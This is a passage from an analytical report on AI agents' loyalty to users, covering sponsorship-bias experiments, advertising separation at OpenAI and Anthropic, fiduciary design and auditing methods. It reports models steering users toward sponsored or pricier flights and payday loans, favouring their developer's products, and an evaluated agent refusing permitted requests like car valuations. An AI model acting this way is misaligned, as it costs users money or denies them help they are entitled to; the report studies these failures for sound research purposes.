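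The argument about instructions is most persuasive for the first flight test. The model had to suggest one flight, and when it answered directly it was not allowed to add anything, so it could not both satisfy the operator and show the user the cheaper option. The assistant also belonged to a booking website. If that website openly earns its money from airlines, it may be in the same position as the car dealers in *Hopcraft*, who owed their customers no duty of loyalty.

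Obedience explains the other results less well. In the payday-loan test, the models were told to promote sponsors only when the user's benefit required it, and it is hard to see why someone who had just gambled away their savings needed an expensive loan. Nobody told the models in the second experiment to keep quiet about sponsorship. In a further test, Wu and colleagues added an order to act only in the customer's best interests, while leaving the line about sponsors in place. Most models then favoured the customer more, though many were still far from doing so every time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini favoured the customer less, which simple obedience would not explain, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time.

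Given the same system prompt, the leading models favoured the sponsor at rates ranging from 28 to 83 percent, so their training must affect how readily they do so.

Even where the models were just following instructions, the user is no better off. If a junior broker sells a client an overpriced fund because his firm told him to, the firm is still disloyal. The objection is about who is to blame. It supports placing the duty on the deployer, who wrote the instruction about sponsors, and Wu and colleagues also want websites held responsible for their chatbots, alongside the companies that supply the models. Developers must separately decide whether their models should follow such an instruction when a user could be hurt, and the near-zero rate for Claude 4.5 Opus on payday loans shows that a model can decline.

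Two later projects help to separate obedience from other causes. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied the party a shopping agent was assigned to. Their paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (September 2026), calls the effect "role-induced sponsorship bias". This raises the possibility that the role a company gives an agent affects how it treats sponsors even without an instruction to favour them, which bears on the legal distinction between a buyer's own agent and a shop's chatbot. Wu and colleagues kept the role nearly constant in the flight tests, where the assistant always worked for the website.

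The other, *AgentDecept* (October 2026), is a set of tests for agents that use apps to complete tasks. It uses a reward instead of a request. The agent learns that its service has a commercial partner, that achieving the partner's preferred outcome earns a substantial bonus, and that the user hasn't been shown this. It still has to complete the user's task, and mentioning the sponsor earns nothing by itself. This comes closer to the temptation that the no-conflict rule is meant to remove, because the agent has something to gain from favouring the sponsor and no order to do so.

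### Expensive choices without a sponsor

Newer models have shown a related problem with no sponsor involved. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments from September 2026 on 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. The agents had access to personal information, such as a profile of the user or their emails. Eight of the 13 systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made the same request. Some still did this when the user explicitly asked for the cheapest option, so wealthier users' taste for comfort cannot fully explain the pattern.

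Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, recommending flights that cost an average of $198 more for wealthy profiles than for poor ones, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). In the earlier flight test, Claude 4.5 Opus was the most restrained of the leading models, and its rates for rich and poor users differed by only 2 points. The two tests measure different things, but buyers of AI services can't assume that a good result will carry over to the next model or to another kind of task.

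Agents could infer wealth from emails that had nothing to do with the purchase. Hiding financial details removed most of the difference. Hiding other details did not, and in the insurance tests it sometimes increased the difference by up to 40 percent, because the agents relied more on the remaining clues.

These agents had no deal with a sponsor, so the extra spending looks more like a breach of the duty of care, or a failure to follow the user's instruction, than like disloyalty. It would look more like disloyalty if a company that earned a percentage of each sale learned of the overspending and did nothing about it. The finding also adds to the doubt about the gap between rich and poor users in the sponsorship tests, since some models may favour expensive flights for rich users even without a sponsor.

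### Favouring the developer's own products

A model's developer can benefit from the model's choices without any outside sponsor. *The Quiet Bundling*, an online newsletter article, describes tests of coding agents, which write software for their users. If that software needs to call an AI model, the agent has to choose a supplier, and whoever runs the software then pays that supplier for each use. Given a free choice, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time.

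When told that the other company's product was the better option, Codex mostly switched to Claude, but Claude kept choosing Anthropic at about the same rate as before. In another test, the agents had to design a system for evaluating answers and could appoint a model as judge. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each tended to appoint itself.

The effect is self-preferencing, but this does not prove that either company trained for it. A coding agent may have seen more examples of its own developer's software and use it more reliably, in which case the choice could even suit the user. That explanation is weaker for Claude when it has been told that the rival is better, although it could reasonably doubt that claim. The cause matters less for the duty of loyalty than whether the developer keeps the preference after learning of it.

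People also ask chatbots which chatbot they should use. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audits models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for this kind of bias, using questions about tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. Most people would expect a company's chatbot to recommend itself, so this conflict is easier to spot than one in generated code, where the choice of supplier can be one line among thousands.

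### From tests to products

View from the Wing is right that the sponsorship tests do not show ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steering their users. Researchers wrote the system prompts, invented the customers and sent the requests directly to the models. The tests show how models behaved when instructed to favour a sponsor, but they don't measure how many deployers give that instruction. A real company might give no such instruction, or a much stronger one than any tested.

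Real products also differ from the tests in ways that could raise or lower the rates. Wu and colleagues used only prompts, and note that a company could instead train a model to favour sponsors or adjust its internal workings directly. They did not test assistants with search, memory or other tools. They also made price the main difference between the options, whereas real travellers also care about things like departure times. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* adds that a model's choice of product does not show that a real person lost out, since that person might ignore the advice or like the product.

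There is little evidence from commercial products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds little direct evidence on commercial systems that gradually change what their users want, and relies mostly on related research on persuasion. The sample from Amazon's shopping agent gave little sign that advertisers could buy a place in its recommendations. ChatGPT displays its advertisements separately from the text, so they do not work like the sponsored flight. A direct test would compare the same product's answers with and without an advertiser's money at stake, but usually only the company can run it.

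## How could an AI system be built so that outside interests do not steer it?

The surest way to keep a seller's deal from influencing a shopping agent is not to make the deal. A company that wants the money can instead try to isolate the deal from the part of the system that chooses products, or train the model to put the user first despite the deal. If the company does neither, users can look for a more independent agent or add their own protective instructions.

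### Refusing the income

Anthropic refuses advertising income from its assistant Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, which was on its website in October 2026, the company promises that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and that the answers will not contain product placements users did not ask for. The company's revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts.

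Anthropic explains its choice not to carry advertisements with the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising income would explore causes such as stress, surroundings and habits. An assistant with advertisements would also have to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic acknowledges that the two aims often coincide, but users would have to wonder which one was behind a given suggestion. The company also rejects advertisements that stay outside the answers, because they would give it an incentive to keep people in the chat, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects advertising to spread once introduced, as it becomes part of revenue targets. The policy is a precaution like the one Lord King took in *Keech v Sandford*.

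The policy is less clear about purchases. Anthropic wants Claude to handle some of them from start to finish, but says that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate any interaction with a third party. In the shopping example, the user initiated the purchase, so this principle alone would not have prevented the agent from paying $450. The promise about advertisers' influence would have prevented it if a seller that pays a commission counts as an advertiser. Anthropic does not mention commissions, and a company could refuse all advertising and still take a percentage of each sale. However, Anthropic also writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" and that it would like to preserve this, which would be hard to reconcile with taking a commission.

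Commercial interests can still steer an assistant whose developer refuses advertisements. Anthropic promises its own users that it will refuse them, but does not mention the products that other companies build on its models. Those companies can still use a system prompt to tell Claude to favour a sponsor, and Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes did so in tests by Wu and colleagues. Affiliate links can reach an assistant through outside tools even if nobody pays the company that runs it. The developer also has an interest in its own sales, and Claude mostly chose Anthropic's software kit in the tests described in *The Quiet Bundling*.

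Anthropic can also change the policy. If it needs to do so, it promises to be transparent about its reasons, but it does not promise advance notice or ask for users' consent. Lange's duty of candour would require notice early enough for users to leave.

### Keeping advertisements apart from answers

OpenAI accepts advertising in ChatGPT. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, sets out a principle of "answer independence", under which advertisements do not influence what ChatGPT tells users and always appear separately, with a label. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, to always offer a way to avoid advertisements, and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

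The test began on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States on the free tier and the cheaper paid tier, Go. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the more expensive subscriptions carry no ads, and free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the separation worked in October:

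1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content) and uses them to find advertisements that might fit.
2. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Other software checks whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user, applies targeting rules and advertisers' budgets, and removes duplicates.
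4. An auction, not the language model, decides the placement and the price.
5. A final check can drop an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. The advertisement appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

ChatGPT's advertising system uses separate models and code from those that write the reply, so ChatGPT can still answer if the advertising system fails. This is evidence of a barrier between the two, because ChatGPT cannot be waiting for the result of an ad auction if it answers while the advertising system is down.

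The barrier is meant to keep anything from the auction out of the answer, but it does not keep the conversation from the advertising system, which also receives the user's past chats and past reactions to advertisements. If a user writes that they can spend up to $500, OpenAI's system could use that figure to choose an advertisement. The seller would not see that figure, since advertisers receive only totals such as the number of views and clicks. Users can turn personalisation off, whereas a human agent would have to ask them before using such information.

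In the shopping example, this kind of barrier works well as long as the assistant only gives advice. Its answer would name the $425 offer, and a labelled advertisement for the $450 seller might appear underneath. The user would see both prices and could ignore the advertisement.

An agent that completes purchases is harder to protect from outside interests, because it chooses one seller and can't show sponsors separately below its choice. The company would have to hide its sponsorship deals from the software that chooses the seller. Even then, the company's income would depend on which seller the software chose, and the company could see from its accounts which version of the software earned more.

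In January 2026, OpenAI also said it expected that users would soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before deciding whether to buy, which would make the barrier harder to see. A user who did this would move, possibly in the same window, from an assistant that is supposed to serve them to a conversation meant to sell them something. Every reply in that conversation would need the same label as the original advertisement.

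OpenAI has restated its principles, but its advertising business has grown and changed. By 21 October, ads were running in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August. In February, OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers were competing, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. By October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI was checking ads for relevance and then making the final selection by auction. That month, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and more tools for measuring ads' results. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that two outside companies were helping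 to sell empty slots.

None of these changes breaks the promise of answer independence, but they resemble the expansion Anthropic predicted, in which advertising grows once a company starts to rely on it.

### Why separation leaves indirect influence

The barrier prevents direct influence. If the hotel chain doubles its bid, the advertisement below the answer may change, but the answer stays the same. In simplified form:

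answer = f(conversation)

advertisement = g(conversation, bids)

Bids do not appear in the first line. But the company chooses f, the model that writes the answers, and the code does not prevent the company from choosing the model that brings in the most advertising money.

Suppose OpenAI is comparing two versions of ChatGPT. The first settles a typical shopping question in four replies, while the second ends each reply with another suggestion, so the conversation runs to six. If each reply earns an average of one cent from advertisements, a million such conversations bring in $40,000 with the first version and $60,000 with the second. Even if no advertiser has influenced either version and every advertisement is separate and labelled, a company that chose by revenue would pick the second version because it keeps people talking longer.

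OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses this problem, and the company adds that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. These promises concern how people at the company make decisions, so separate code cannot enforce them. A company could also keep that first promise and still get longer sessions. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery raises both users' ratings and their wish to come back, so a developer that trained on ratings alone would gain return visits, and more chances to show advertisements, without ever using time as a target.

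Similarly, Benthall and Shekman write that a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in a way that gets users to consent without understanding what they are agreeing to, even if no designer intended it.

Choosing which topics carry advertisements creates another indirect influence. OpenAI does not allow them near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. This protects people when they are most vulnerable, but it also means that only some answers can earn money. A user who can't sleep might be ill or might need a better mattress. An advertisement can appear if ChatGPT talks about bedding, but not if it treats the question as one about health. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a model could reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of highly personal questions. Honest mistakes are likely, but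 a company that profits from one kind of mistake has less reason to correct it. It would also gain by defining health narrowly, or by putting more work into the model's shopping advice than into its answers about insomnia. OpenAI is not known to have acted on these incentives.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that advertisements had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. This suggests that people tolerate the advertisements, but it reveals little about indirect influence. Users who cannot see a change in how the model was trained would report the same trust whether or not there had been one. (NYU Stern makes a related point about auditing, which is that users cannot check for such changes without access to the training.)

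A company could reduce indirect influence by keeping advertising revenue out of decisions about the model, much as Lange would keep engagement teams away from the system's design. According to the trade site Communicate, the head of OpenAI's advertising effort has described an internal ranking that puts user trust first, then value to users, value to advertisers, and revenue last. Under such a ranking, staff would reject the six-reply model if they recognised that the extra replies were worthless to users. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has publicly doubted that the company will keep to its principles given its commercial incentives.

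### Training the model to put the user first

If a conflict of interest remains, the developer can train the model to resist it. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, and use it to guide training.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address". A model faces such a situation with the shopping user, who set a limit but never asked for the lower of two prices. The revised Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls the first value the foundation and describes it as "understanding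 and helping people pursue what matters to them".

In the shopping example, the user and the deployer want different things. The Spec handles conflicting instructions through a chain of command. OpenAI sets boundaries, deployers (which OpenAI calls developers) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. This puts the deployer's instructions before the user's, whereas a duty of loyalty would put the user's interests before the deployer's. If the system prompt favours the $450 seller, a model that follows the chain of command will buy at $450 unless one of OpenAI's boundaries forbids it.

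The other values could still lead the model to the cheaper offer. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does, which makes it harder to hide the reason for its choice. Care includes following relevant professional norms, and a professional buyer's norms forbid secret commissions. But the model would have to recognise that it is acting as a professional buyer and decide that this norm outweighs an instruction from the company that deployed it.

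A model could learn how to make that decision from worked examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because several reasons support the same answer, so the model doesn't learn what to do in difficult cases. He finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. If he is right, the revision alone probably did not much change how OpenAI's models treat sponsors.

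Anthropic's constitution describes three "principals" that Claude must weigh when deciding how to help: Anthropic, the operators that build on its models, and users. Anthropic offers Claude rules of thumb for weighing them, and may add guidelines on specific subjects that take precedence over general helpfulness, provided that they never conflict with the constitution. In the shopping example, the operator is the company with the deal, so its interest is directly opposed to the user's. A human buying agent would have only one of them as a client, but Claude has to weigh both, and the result depends on how it does so.

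Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also mentions the company's own interest, calling Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success, which, in turn, is central to our mission". The passage explains that Anthropic wants revenue partly to pay for research on the most advanced models. It does not tell Claude to earn that revenue, and stating the interest is more candid than omitting it. Even so, if a bank taught its advisers that its profits served a great cause, clients would have reason to worry about the advice, even if the advisers were sincere.

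A more basic weakness of training is that developers cannot be sure what a model will learn from it. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still learning how the goals it gives a model translate into behavior. It gives this as a reason not to add advertising incentives, but the same uncertainty is an equally good reason not to rely on a written ranking of interests. The sponsorship tests suggest that training protects users better when the harm is severe. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested payday lenders to people in financial trouble, but it recommended the overpriced flight far more often. Training may protect users even less against a milder harm, such as an unnecessary $25 on a shopping bill.

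Adding an instruction to the system prompt costs less than training and is easier to undo. It only partly worked for GPT-4o in tests by Maier and colleagues, and a deployer that wrote such an instruction could delete it as soon as it signed a deal with an outside party.

The Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* criticises the comparison with professionals itself. It argues that people allow senior professionals discretion because those professionals are accountable, since they hold licences and can lose their jobs or be sued. Claude receives similar discretion without this accountability. The criticism is correct about the software, but Marks and Lange would answer that the company can be held accountable instead. For that to work, a court would need to treat the published ranking of interests as a commitment that users can rely on, not just as a description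 of what the company hopes for.

### Leaving protection to the user

The weakest method requires nothing of the company with the conflict of interest. A user who distrusts the shopping agent can switch to one whose provider has no deals with sellers, perhaps for a subscription fee. The user can also ask for a neutral table of all the offers. In the tests by Maier and colleagues, asking for such a table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations.

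An independent agent needs access to shops, and shops can refuse it, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse. Once in, it must still rely on what it finds there, including rankings that sellers have paid for and descriptions written to appeal to software. An independent agent can also leak what its user can pay, as the buying agents did in Alavi and Nozari's experiment.

Users also have to know that an agent is independent, but its provider may have interests they cannot see. As a practical compromise, a user can ask a rival company's agent to check a large purchase before paying. In the shopping example, the second agent would probably find the $425 offer, unless both agents used the same search platform and that platform had left out the cheaper seller.

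ChatGPT's settings are another protection of this kind. Users can dismiss an advertisement, find out why they saw it, delete their advertising data or opt out altogether. These controls determine which advertisements appear but do not affect how OpenAI trains the model, so they cannot remove the indirect influence described above.

### A design procedure for a loyal agent

A designer using any of these methods must still decide whom the system should serve and what serving them involves. Benthall and Shekman offer a six-step procedure for this. Each step is a group of questions for anyone who designs or audits a system with fiduciary duties. The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones.

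| Step | Main question | Possible answer for the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the setting, and what purposes, roles and norms does it have? | Buying goods on a consumer's behalf |
| Identification | Who are the principals, and do some take priority? | The user, and not the sellers |
| Assessment | How does the designer find out what is in their interest? | The right item at a low total cost from a reliable seller |
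| Aggregation | How are several principals' interests combined? | Relevant only if, say, a family shares the agent |
| Loyalty | Does the system pursue those interests, and which specific duties apply? | No reward for commissions; disclosure of conflicts; confidentiality |
| Care | How prudent must the system be, and are its default assumptions good enough? | A thorough search and fair treatment of unfamiliar sellers |

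For the first step, Benthall and Shekman recommend Contextual Integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A buyer may tell their own agent that they can spend $500, but the agent would break those norms by passing the figure to a seller. Whether the duty of loyalty exists also depends on the context, since a shop's own chatbot has a different role from an agent that shops for one person.

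A company with a deal could most easily go wrong at the second step. Benthall and Shekman observe that most AI systems are designed mainly to benefit whoever deploys them. If the designer of the shopping agent listed partner sellers as principals alongside the user, the $450 purchase would look like a reasonable compromise between their interests. The designer has to draw the list from the law and the social setting, not from the company's contracts.

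The third step requires a measure of the user's interests. Benthall and Shekman advise against letting the system keep learning this measure during use, because it can then influence the evidence it learns from. For example, a user of the shopping agent who never hears of the $425 offer accepts the $450 purchase without complaint. If the agent counts acceptance as approval, it learns that this user doesn't mind paying $450, and it becomes more confident with each purchase.

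An agent serving a single shopper doesn't need aggregation, so the next decision is how to build loyalty into it. Benthall and Shekman divide loyalty into a general rule and a set of specific duties. The general rule is that the design must not conflict with the principals' best interests. They suggest a lexicographic method for cases where some principals take priority over others, which satisfies the first group's interests completely before considering the second's.

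The same method shows the problem with giving the company's interests a small weight. Suppose one seller charges $425 and another charges $450 but pays the company a $40 commission. If the designer makes the user's money count one and a half times as much as the company's, the user's $25 saving is worth 37.5 points and the commission 40, so the agent buys at $450. A lexicographic agent compares the prices first, so it buys at $425 however large the commission is.

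But if both sellers charge $425, the lexicographic agent may break the tie in favour of the seller that pays a commission. The user loses nothing, but the no-profit rule still applies to the commission. A designer who wanted to meet that stricter standard would leave the commission out of the calculation entirely.

The specific duties cover cases that the general rule handles badly. Benthall and Shekman mention research showing that a system can do unlimited damage by pursuing an objective that leaves something out. They suggest that the system tell the user when it notices such a gap and ask for more information. If the $425 seller accepts no returns and the agent does not know how much the user cares about returns, it should ask before buying. Confidentiality prevents the agent from using the $500 limit for the company's benefit, and data minimisation means it should not keep the figure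 after the purchase.

The sixth step, care, includes checking the system's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions it falls back on when it has little data. In the language of probability:

odds after seeing the evidence = strength of the evidence × odds assumed beforehand

Suppose the agent assumes that an unfamiliar seller has a 30 percent chance of being reliable. A few good reviews multiply the odds by only 1.2, which raises the chance to 34 percent, so the agent passes over the seller. For a large seller with thousands of successful orders, the evidence might multiply the odds by 50 and raise the chance to 96 percent. If the $425 offer comes from a small new shop, the agent may reject it almost entirely because of the starting assumption. Benthall and Shekman warn that designers often leave such assumptions at the software's default. An overly cautious default is a lapse of care. The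 company would also be disloyal if it knew that the default favoured the large sellers it had deals with and kept it for that reason.

Benthall and Shekman describe their procedure as "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law. They also wrote it for an organisation that already owes fiduciary duties and wants to meet them. A company that wanted to keep its deal could give convenient answers at the second step and then follow the rest faithfully.

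### Disclose, remove or decline

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Jacob Erickson, May 2026) proposes that a conversational agent with a conflict of interest must disclose it, eliminate it or refuse service. To decide whether a conflict needs disclosing, the designer asks whether a reasonable person would consider the agent compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for advice on small-business loans on a platform that payday lenders have paid, and the agent has to disclose the payment. In another, a user asks Grok about Elon Musk, and Grok reminds the user that Musk is its owner. Only selling the company would remove the second conflict, so disclosure may be the best the agent can do. If a conflict would harm the user enough, the agent may decline to answer and explain why.

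The three options lead to different results for the shopping agent. The agent could tell the user that the $450 seller pays its company and that the same item is available for $425, then let the user decide. The company could end the deal, and the agent would then buy at $425. Or the agent could explain that it cannot choose fairly between the two sellers and leave the purchase to the user. Declining works best if the agent refuses only the part affected by the conflict. For example, a user who needs money for rent is better off if the agent skips the sponsored lenders but still helps look for emergency assistance.

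An agent can only disclose a conflict it has information about. If a search platform has removed the $425 offer because its seller pays less, the model cannot report that. Separation deliberately creates the same problem, because it protects the answer by keeping the company's deals out of the model's reach. A company can have both separation and disclosure if other software adds the disclosure after the model has finished, as ChatGPT does when it labels advertisements. For an agent that makes purchases, this could be a notice on the payment screen, generated from the company's list of commercial partners.

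Under the proposal, companies would still want engagement, but they would have to put the user's best interests first. To the objection that such duties are impractical, Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices have long had comparable ones. The comparison is weaker for an assistant that answers questions on every subject, because its provider may have commercial ties in hundreds of markets. A list of partners, updated whenever the company signs a contract, would make financial conflicts manageable, but not political or ideological ones.

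The paper also does not rank the three options, whereas Lange puts eliminating the conflict first. Without a ranking, the company that made the deal chooses, and some options cost it more than others. Ending the deal costs it the $40 commission on every sale, and declining may lose it the customer. Disclosure costs it only the commissions from users who read the notice and change their minds.

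## How could anyone check that an AI system is loyal?

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a hotel in Lisbon. The agent chooses the Harbour at $220 a night over the Garden at $180, and the Harbour pays the agent's company a commission. The commission may have influenced the choice. But the Harbour might also be the better hotel for the traveller, because it is quieter or has a fairer cancellation policy, or the agent might have made a mistake. The traveller can't tell from a single booking which explanation is right.

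Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent reserves an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. They call such breaches "by design invisible to the user". Users may never see the options the agent rejected, and each user usually loses too little to bother investigating. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a workshop at Stanford in April 2025, argues that outsiders must be able to verify promises of loyalty, for instance through independent audits and simulated shops.

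### Moving the sponsorship

A tester can separate the effect of a hotel's payments from that of its merits by changing only the payments. The tester gives the agent the same user, request and two hotels many times, with the Harbour as the sponsor in half of the trials and the Garden in the other half. The hotels' merits stay constant, so they cannot explain a difference in the agent's choices between the two halves.

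Here is an example with invented numbers. The agent recommends the Harbour in 47 of 100 trials when the Harbour pays, and in 10 of 100 when the Garden pays. Moving the sponsorship has changed the recommendation rate by 37 percentage points. Because a model's answers vary from one trial to the next, some of that could be chance. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11

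The true difference therefore probably lies between about 26 and 48 points, which is far too large to be an accident.

The 47 recommendations mean little without the comparison. If the agent had recommended the Harbour 47 times in both halves, the test would have shown no sign that the sponsorship mattered, even though the agent often recommended a sponsor.

In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei define commercial influence by a similar comparison, except that their baseline has no sponsor at all:

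influence = probability of recommending the Harbour with the deal − probability without any deal

A third set of trials, with no sponsor, would provide this baseline. If the agent recommended the Harbour 30 times in those trials, the Harbour's sponsorship would account for 17 of the 37 points and the Garden's sponsorship for the other 20.

Galoob and Leib argue that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary deliberates. The test is also relevant to this, because it can show that a payment affected the decision even if nobody has looked inside the model.

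The test can miss conflicts that don't depend on a particular sponsor. If every hotel pays the company 15 percent of the bill, the tester has no sponsorship to move from one hotel to another, but the company still earns more from expensive hotels. The tester would have to vary the commission rate instead, as Wu and colleagues did in one of their flight tests.

### Why slight steering is hard to catch

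Smaller effects need many more trials. Testers often want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that really exists, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the recommendation rates without and with the sponsorship, each group needs about this many trials:

trials per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Effect of the sponsorship | Trials needed in each group |
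|---|---|
| From 50% to 70% | about 90 |
| From 50% to 60% | about 385 |
| From 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |
| From 50% to 51% | about 39,200 |

A shift from 50 to 55 percent may be worth a lot to the company. If its agent makes ten million one-night bookings like this a year, the shift moves 500,000 of them to the hotel that costs $40 more, and users pay an extra $20 million. To detect the shift, an outsider would have to send more than 3,000 requests before the company blocked the account or updated the model. The result would also apply only to that kind of request, since an agent might be neutral about hotels in Lisbon and biased about car hire.

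### Keeping everything else the same

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* shows how much care such experiments need. The researchers built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each type of product, they created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products' positions and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". This let them estimate the effect of each feature separately.

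By their estimates, GPT-4.1 would choose a product in the top left corner almost nine times as often as an identical one in the bottom right. A tester who always listed the sponsored hotel first could easily mistake this position bias for disloyalty. Telling the models to ignore position did little, so the tester has to shuffle the order.

The researchers also tested for plain mistakes. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one about 9 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced the models in this study, but any new agent will have its own error rate, and a tester needs to know that rate before blaming a bad choice on a sponsor.

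Results can also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so testers need to repeat their tests after each update. They also need to check their own software, since small faults like those described in *Just Ask for a Table* can hide most of an effect.

The mock shop experiment varied a label that the models could read. A secret deal would more likely work through the system prompt or the ranking, which an outsider can't switch on and off. A tester with something to sell could come closer to testing such a deal by buying a sponsorship, pausing it on randomly chosen days, and recording whether the agent's supposedly independent recommendations changed. This would test only how the agent treats that one seller.

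### Testing an agent against written duties

*Loyal Agent Evals* checks an agent against a list of duties. Daniel "Dazza" Greenwood wrote it for Loyal Agents, an initiative that Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes as a collaboration between Consumer Reports and a Stanford research group.

Greenwood notes that companies offering leading AI products generally don't accept any fiduciary duties in their consumer terms. He therefore writes the duties into a sample contract. Because nobody can score an instruction to act in good faith, he translates the duties into behaviour that a tester can observe, such as disclosing a commission or asking for confirmation before buying. The tests don't require anyone to infer what happens inside the model, so they work on any agent whose behaviour can be captured as text.

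In the April 2026 run, the agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old model. Its system prompt set out its duties and the user's limits, such as a maximum of $200 per purchase. The agent faced 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. Seven programs that apply fixed rules checked specific points, such as how it handled commissions. A language model then judged each answer against a description of what a loyal agent would do.

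The judge passed all 7 business answers and 33 of the 40 consumer answers. In the seven consumer answers that failed, the agent refused to do something it was allowed to do. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also declined to recommend a restaurant. It had read limits on purchases as limits on everything. Greenwood warns that an agent with many cautionary instructions may become too cautious to be useful.

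The run provides much less evidence about conflicts of interest. The scorer for conflicts applied to only 3 of the 47 scenarios, and the agent passed all three. An agent that gave in to a commission half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. In one of the scenarios, the agent was supposed to disclose affiliate ties openly when recommending televisions, but it didn't. The scorer still passed it, though the judge gave it only 0.50 out of 1.

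An earlier run, in December 2025, overstated the agent's performance on conflicts of interest because it counted scenarios with no sign of a commission as passes. Greenwood corrected this, and the April run marks those scenarios as not applicable. The check for confirmation before a purchase still has a similar problem. The agent passed it in all 47 scenarios, including the restaurant scenario, where there was nothing to buy.

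The scorers also judge each scenario from a single answer, so they can't tell whether a commission changed the recommendation. Running each scenario again with the commission moved to another seller would combine the two methods. Greenwood does not present the results as proof of loyalty. He notes that the tests don't cover long conversations, deliberate attempts to manipulate the agent, or the possibility that a model's training overrides its contract.

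### What an outside tester cannot see

Both methods start from what an agent does with the offers it receives, but a company can favour a seller before the offers reach the agent. Qiu and Mei note that outside auditors usually can't see the ranking scores that determine what a model reads. An agent's choice of tool can affect sellers even more than ranking does. If the agent searches Expedia and not Booking.com, it won't see a hotel listed only on Booking.com, whereas a search engine that demotes a hotel still lists it. Outsiders can query some tools directly, as Pouryousef and colleagues did, but they can't query a company's private ranking system.

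A new test account also lacks a real customer's history. An agent that remembers five years of a customer's purchases may steer that customer towards expensive hotels but treat the tester fairly.

The tester also doesn't know which sellers pay, so they might have to test all 40 sellers on a platform. If each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, about two sellers would appear to get special treatment even if the agent were neutral.

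Records held by the company could fill most of these gaps:

| What the tester cannot see | What the company could provide |
|---|---|
| Offers that the platform removed or ranked low | Logs of all matching offers, their ranking scores and the list the model received |
| Different treatment of real customers | Samples of real requests and recommendations, with identifying details removed |
| Who pays, and how much | A dated list of commercial partners and commission rates |
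| Instructions to favour a seller | Every version of the system prompt |
| Changes that the company made for revenue | Results of its experiments, and its reasons for choosing each version |

With these records, an auditor could replay thousands of real requests with the commissions removed, which would make even a 5-point shift easy to find. The auditor could also check the dates of the deals, since the company would need to explain a sudden rise in recommendations for a seller just after that seller signed a contract. Records of the company's own experiments could also expose indirect influence, for instance if the company chose the six-reply chatbot because of its advertising revenue.

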